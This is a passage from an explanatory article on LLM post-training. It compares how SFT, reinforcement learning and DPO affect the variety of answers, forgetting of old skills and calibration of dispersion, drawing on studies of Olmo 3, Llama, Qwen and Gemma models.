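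Majority voting, which picks the most common of 16 answers, shows a similar effect. On GSM8K, it raised the pretrained model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4, although Think had little room to improve. A fairer comparison uses two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. Voting raised an RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and that of a Think model answering without written reasoning by 7. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied as the Think model's.

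### Better stories that resemble one another

Quality and variety conflicted most in creative writing. GPT-4.1 mini compared the finished models' stories with the pretrained model's stories for the same prompts, and preferred both the Think and the Instruct stories 97.3% of the time. But among 16 stories for one prompt, the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6.

The finished models did not repeat their words, so a test that counted words would have shown an increase in variety. Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, even though its stories became more alike, with the distance between their embeddings falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

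The judge compared stories in pairs, so it didn't penalize a story for resembling the other 15 from the same model. The finished models are clearly better for someone who wants one story, but a teacher who wants a different story for every pupil would soon run out of new ones. Some of the pretrained model's variety probably came from rambling or incoherent stories, which can't be removed from the comparison by checking answers, because a story has no correct answer.

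The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the variety in their stories but won only about half of the comparisons with the pretrained model. Their rewards had not trained them to write better stories.

Think lost even more variety, 78%, on PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes disputed moral and political subjects. This could mean users hear fewer points of view, but Karouzos and colleagues caution that their scores measure how far answers differ and don't show which viewpoints have disappeared.

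### Switching off the written reasoning

Reasoning before answering might itself have made the Think models' answers similar. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each response, so the model had to answer immediately. They conclude that this never restores variety, but their detailed results support that conclusion for most tasks and not for summaries. The table compares the finished Think model with and without reasoning. Quality is accuracy for GSM8K and, for the other tasks, the win rate against reference summaries or the pretrained model's stories.

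| Task | Variety: pretrained | Variety: with reasoning | Variety: without | Quality: with reasoning | Quality: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 | 93% | 75% |
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 | 97% | 93% |
| Reddit summaries | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |

Without reasoning, the Reddit summaries regained most of their variety, but many were much worse. The added variety probably came from errors rather than good alternatives. On mathematics, suppressing the reasoning lowered accuracy without increasing variety. These results mostly support the broader conclusion that users can't recover good, varied answers by turning off a Think model's reasoning. However, the test was unfamiliar to the models, which had learned to reason first, and it didn't measure the variety of the reasoning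 itself.

### Reinforcement learning can forget less than SFT

Two papers from 2025 found a similar difference between SFT and reinforcement learning in how much the model forgets, measured as the drop in accuracy on tasks outside the new training. Both used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no learned reward model.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each model learned one of three tasks: IFEval's constraints, the exam questions of MMLU, or Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target. They then tested each model on the other two tasks and on mathematics and safety. The answers used for SFT came from a larger Llama model. The table gives, in percentage points, the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the others, where a negative drop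 is an improvement.

| Trained task and model | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2; 27.8 | 18.4; 3.4 |
| IFEval, Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2; 5.6 | 17.0; 0.2 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 11.1; 38.5 | 14.6; −0.2 |
| MMLU, Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.4; 14.6 | 8.4; 0.2 |
| Countdown, Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5; 36.4 | 60.4; −0.5 |
| Countdown, Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.4; 29.2 | 29.2; −0.3 |

SFT taught IFEval's constraints better, but it did far more damage elsewhere. A lower learning rate reduced the damage and also the gain.

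Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a robot model to pick up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method to compare models with equal success on the new task. Reinforcement learning again preserved old abilities better, even without a KL penalty.

They also found that forgetting can be predicted from the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task's prompts. This divergence is averaged over the original model's outputs, whereas RLHF's penalty is averaged over the trained model's. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the weights explained at most 58% in the image experiment, which matters when judging remedies that work on the weights, such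 as weight averaging.

The image experiment shows why two equally successful models can differ in how far they have moved from the starting model. A network had to label pictures of digits, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Suppose the network starts with probabilities of 60% for "4", 20% for "8" and 20% for "7" when shown a 4. The closest policy that is always right drops "7" and keeps the rest in proportion, giving 75% for "4" and 25% for "8". This is also the target in Khalifa and colleagues' distribution matching. SFT on labels that call every even digit "0" also achieves a perfect score, but it moves all the probability to "0", which had none at the start.

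Reinforcement learning trains on-policy, on answers the current model has just generated. It can therefore only strengthen what the model already does some of the time, and it has no outside text to imitate. Lambert likewise distinguishes SFT, where the samples come from the training data, from reinforcement learning, where they come from the model itself. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether on-policy training explains why reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. When they removed the penalties for wrong answers, the model still forgot little. SimPO, which learns from both good and bad answers but takes them from outside the model, caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

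Chen and colleagues also credit on-policy data. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. SFT on answers that the model generated afresh before each pass over the data caused little or no forgetting, and its accuracy was about the same as ordinary SFT's or better. This method takes less compute than full reinforcement learning.

One of their results doesn't fit the KL explanation well. SFT on correct answers collected once from the starting model caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. It should have caused little, because those answers are samples from the closest policy that always succeeds. The model may have fitted the particular samples too closely instead of learning the distribution behind them. Chen and colleagues report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their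 experiments.

On-policy training also doesn't guarantee that a model stays close to its starting point. The GPT-2 models that Korbak and colleagues trained with REINFORCE learned from their own outputs too, and still drifted into repetitive nonsense. Training on mathematics and tool use may be safer because nonsense rarely earns the reward. Training with a learned reward model that overrates some strange outputs is closer to the GPT-2 case, but neither of the 2025 papers tested such a reward model.

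### SFT can also leave a model too varied

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety against the pretrained model, which isn't always the right standard. A model that imitates survey respondents should be as varied as they are, and no more. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) therefore compare a model with the population its SFT data came from. They calculate how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, then divide the model's rate by the population's. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

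If people split 60%, 30% and 10% between three answers, two random people match with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. If a model splits 80%, 15% and 5%, two of its answers match with probability 0.665, so the ratio of model to human is 1.45. If the model splits 40%, 30% and 30%, the ratio is 0.74.

Learning from a small sample pushes the ratio up. If the population splits evenly between two answers, one sample might produce a model that splits 70–30 and another a model that splits 30–70. The two models average out to the right split, but two answers from the same model match 58% of the time instead of 50%. The starting model can push the ratio down if its answers are more varied than the population's and SFT only partly corrects this. Skobelev and colleagues found both errors when they trained small models on artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew.

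They then fine-tuned four Gemma and Qwen models on real answers. The models had about 2 to 4 billion parameters and were already instruction-tuned. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On human solutions to programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were too varied and others too uniform. With enough SFT data, the ratios came close to 1 on the surveys and moved towards 1 from both sides on the programming problems.

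A mathematical bound supports this pattern. The two matching probabilities can differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the population to the model, so a divergence of 0.01 allows a difference of at most 0.1. SFT that fits its data accurately therefore reproduces the data's variety, whether wide or narrow.

### Broader sources for SFT answers

In the Think lineage, SFT used more than two million examples, mostly written by two models, and may have taught Olmo 3 those models' narrow range of answers. Karouzos and colleagues favour this interpretation, and advise developers who value variety to collect answers from several models with different training. Variety fell even though the prompts were broad, so adding more topics while keeping the same two models might not help much.

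The evidence for this advice is correlational. Compared with Think's data, the Instruct data had more sources, no written reasoning and added examples of calling software functions. Any of these differences could have restored variety, and so could retraining by itself, since the model had already narrowed. All the results also come from one model family at one size. Springer and colleagues ran a controlled test in which SFT on fewer topics produced narrower stories. This is better evidence that SFT data can cause loss of variety, but the test varied the topics, not the number of teachers.

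Broader SFT data may not be enough, even if the explanation is right. Instruct had 62% of the original variety after SFT but only 34% at the end, slightly less than Think. A direct test would start several SFT runs from the same pretrained model, with the same prompts and the same number of answers, and vary only how many models wrote the answers. It would also have to track each run through DPO, the stage where the Instruct lineage lost most of the variety it had regained.
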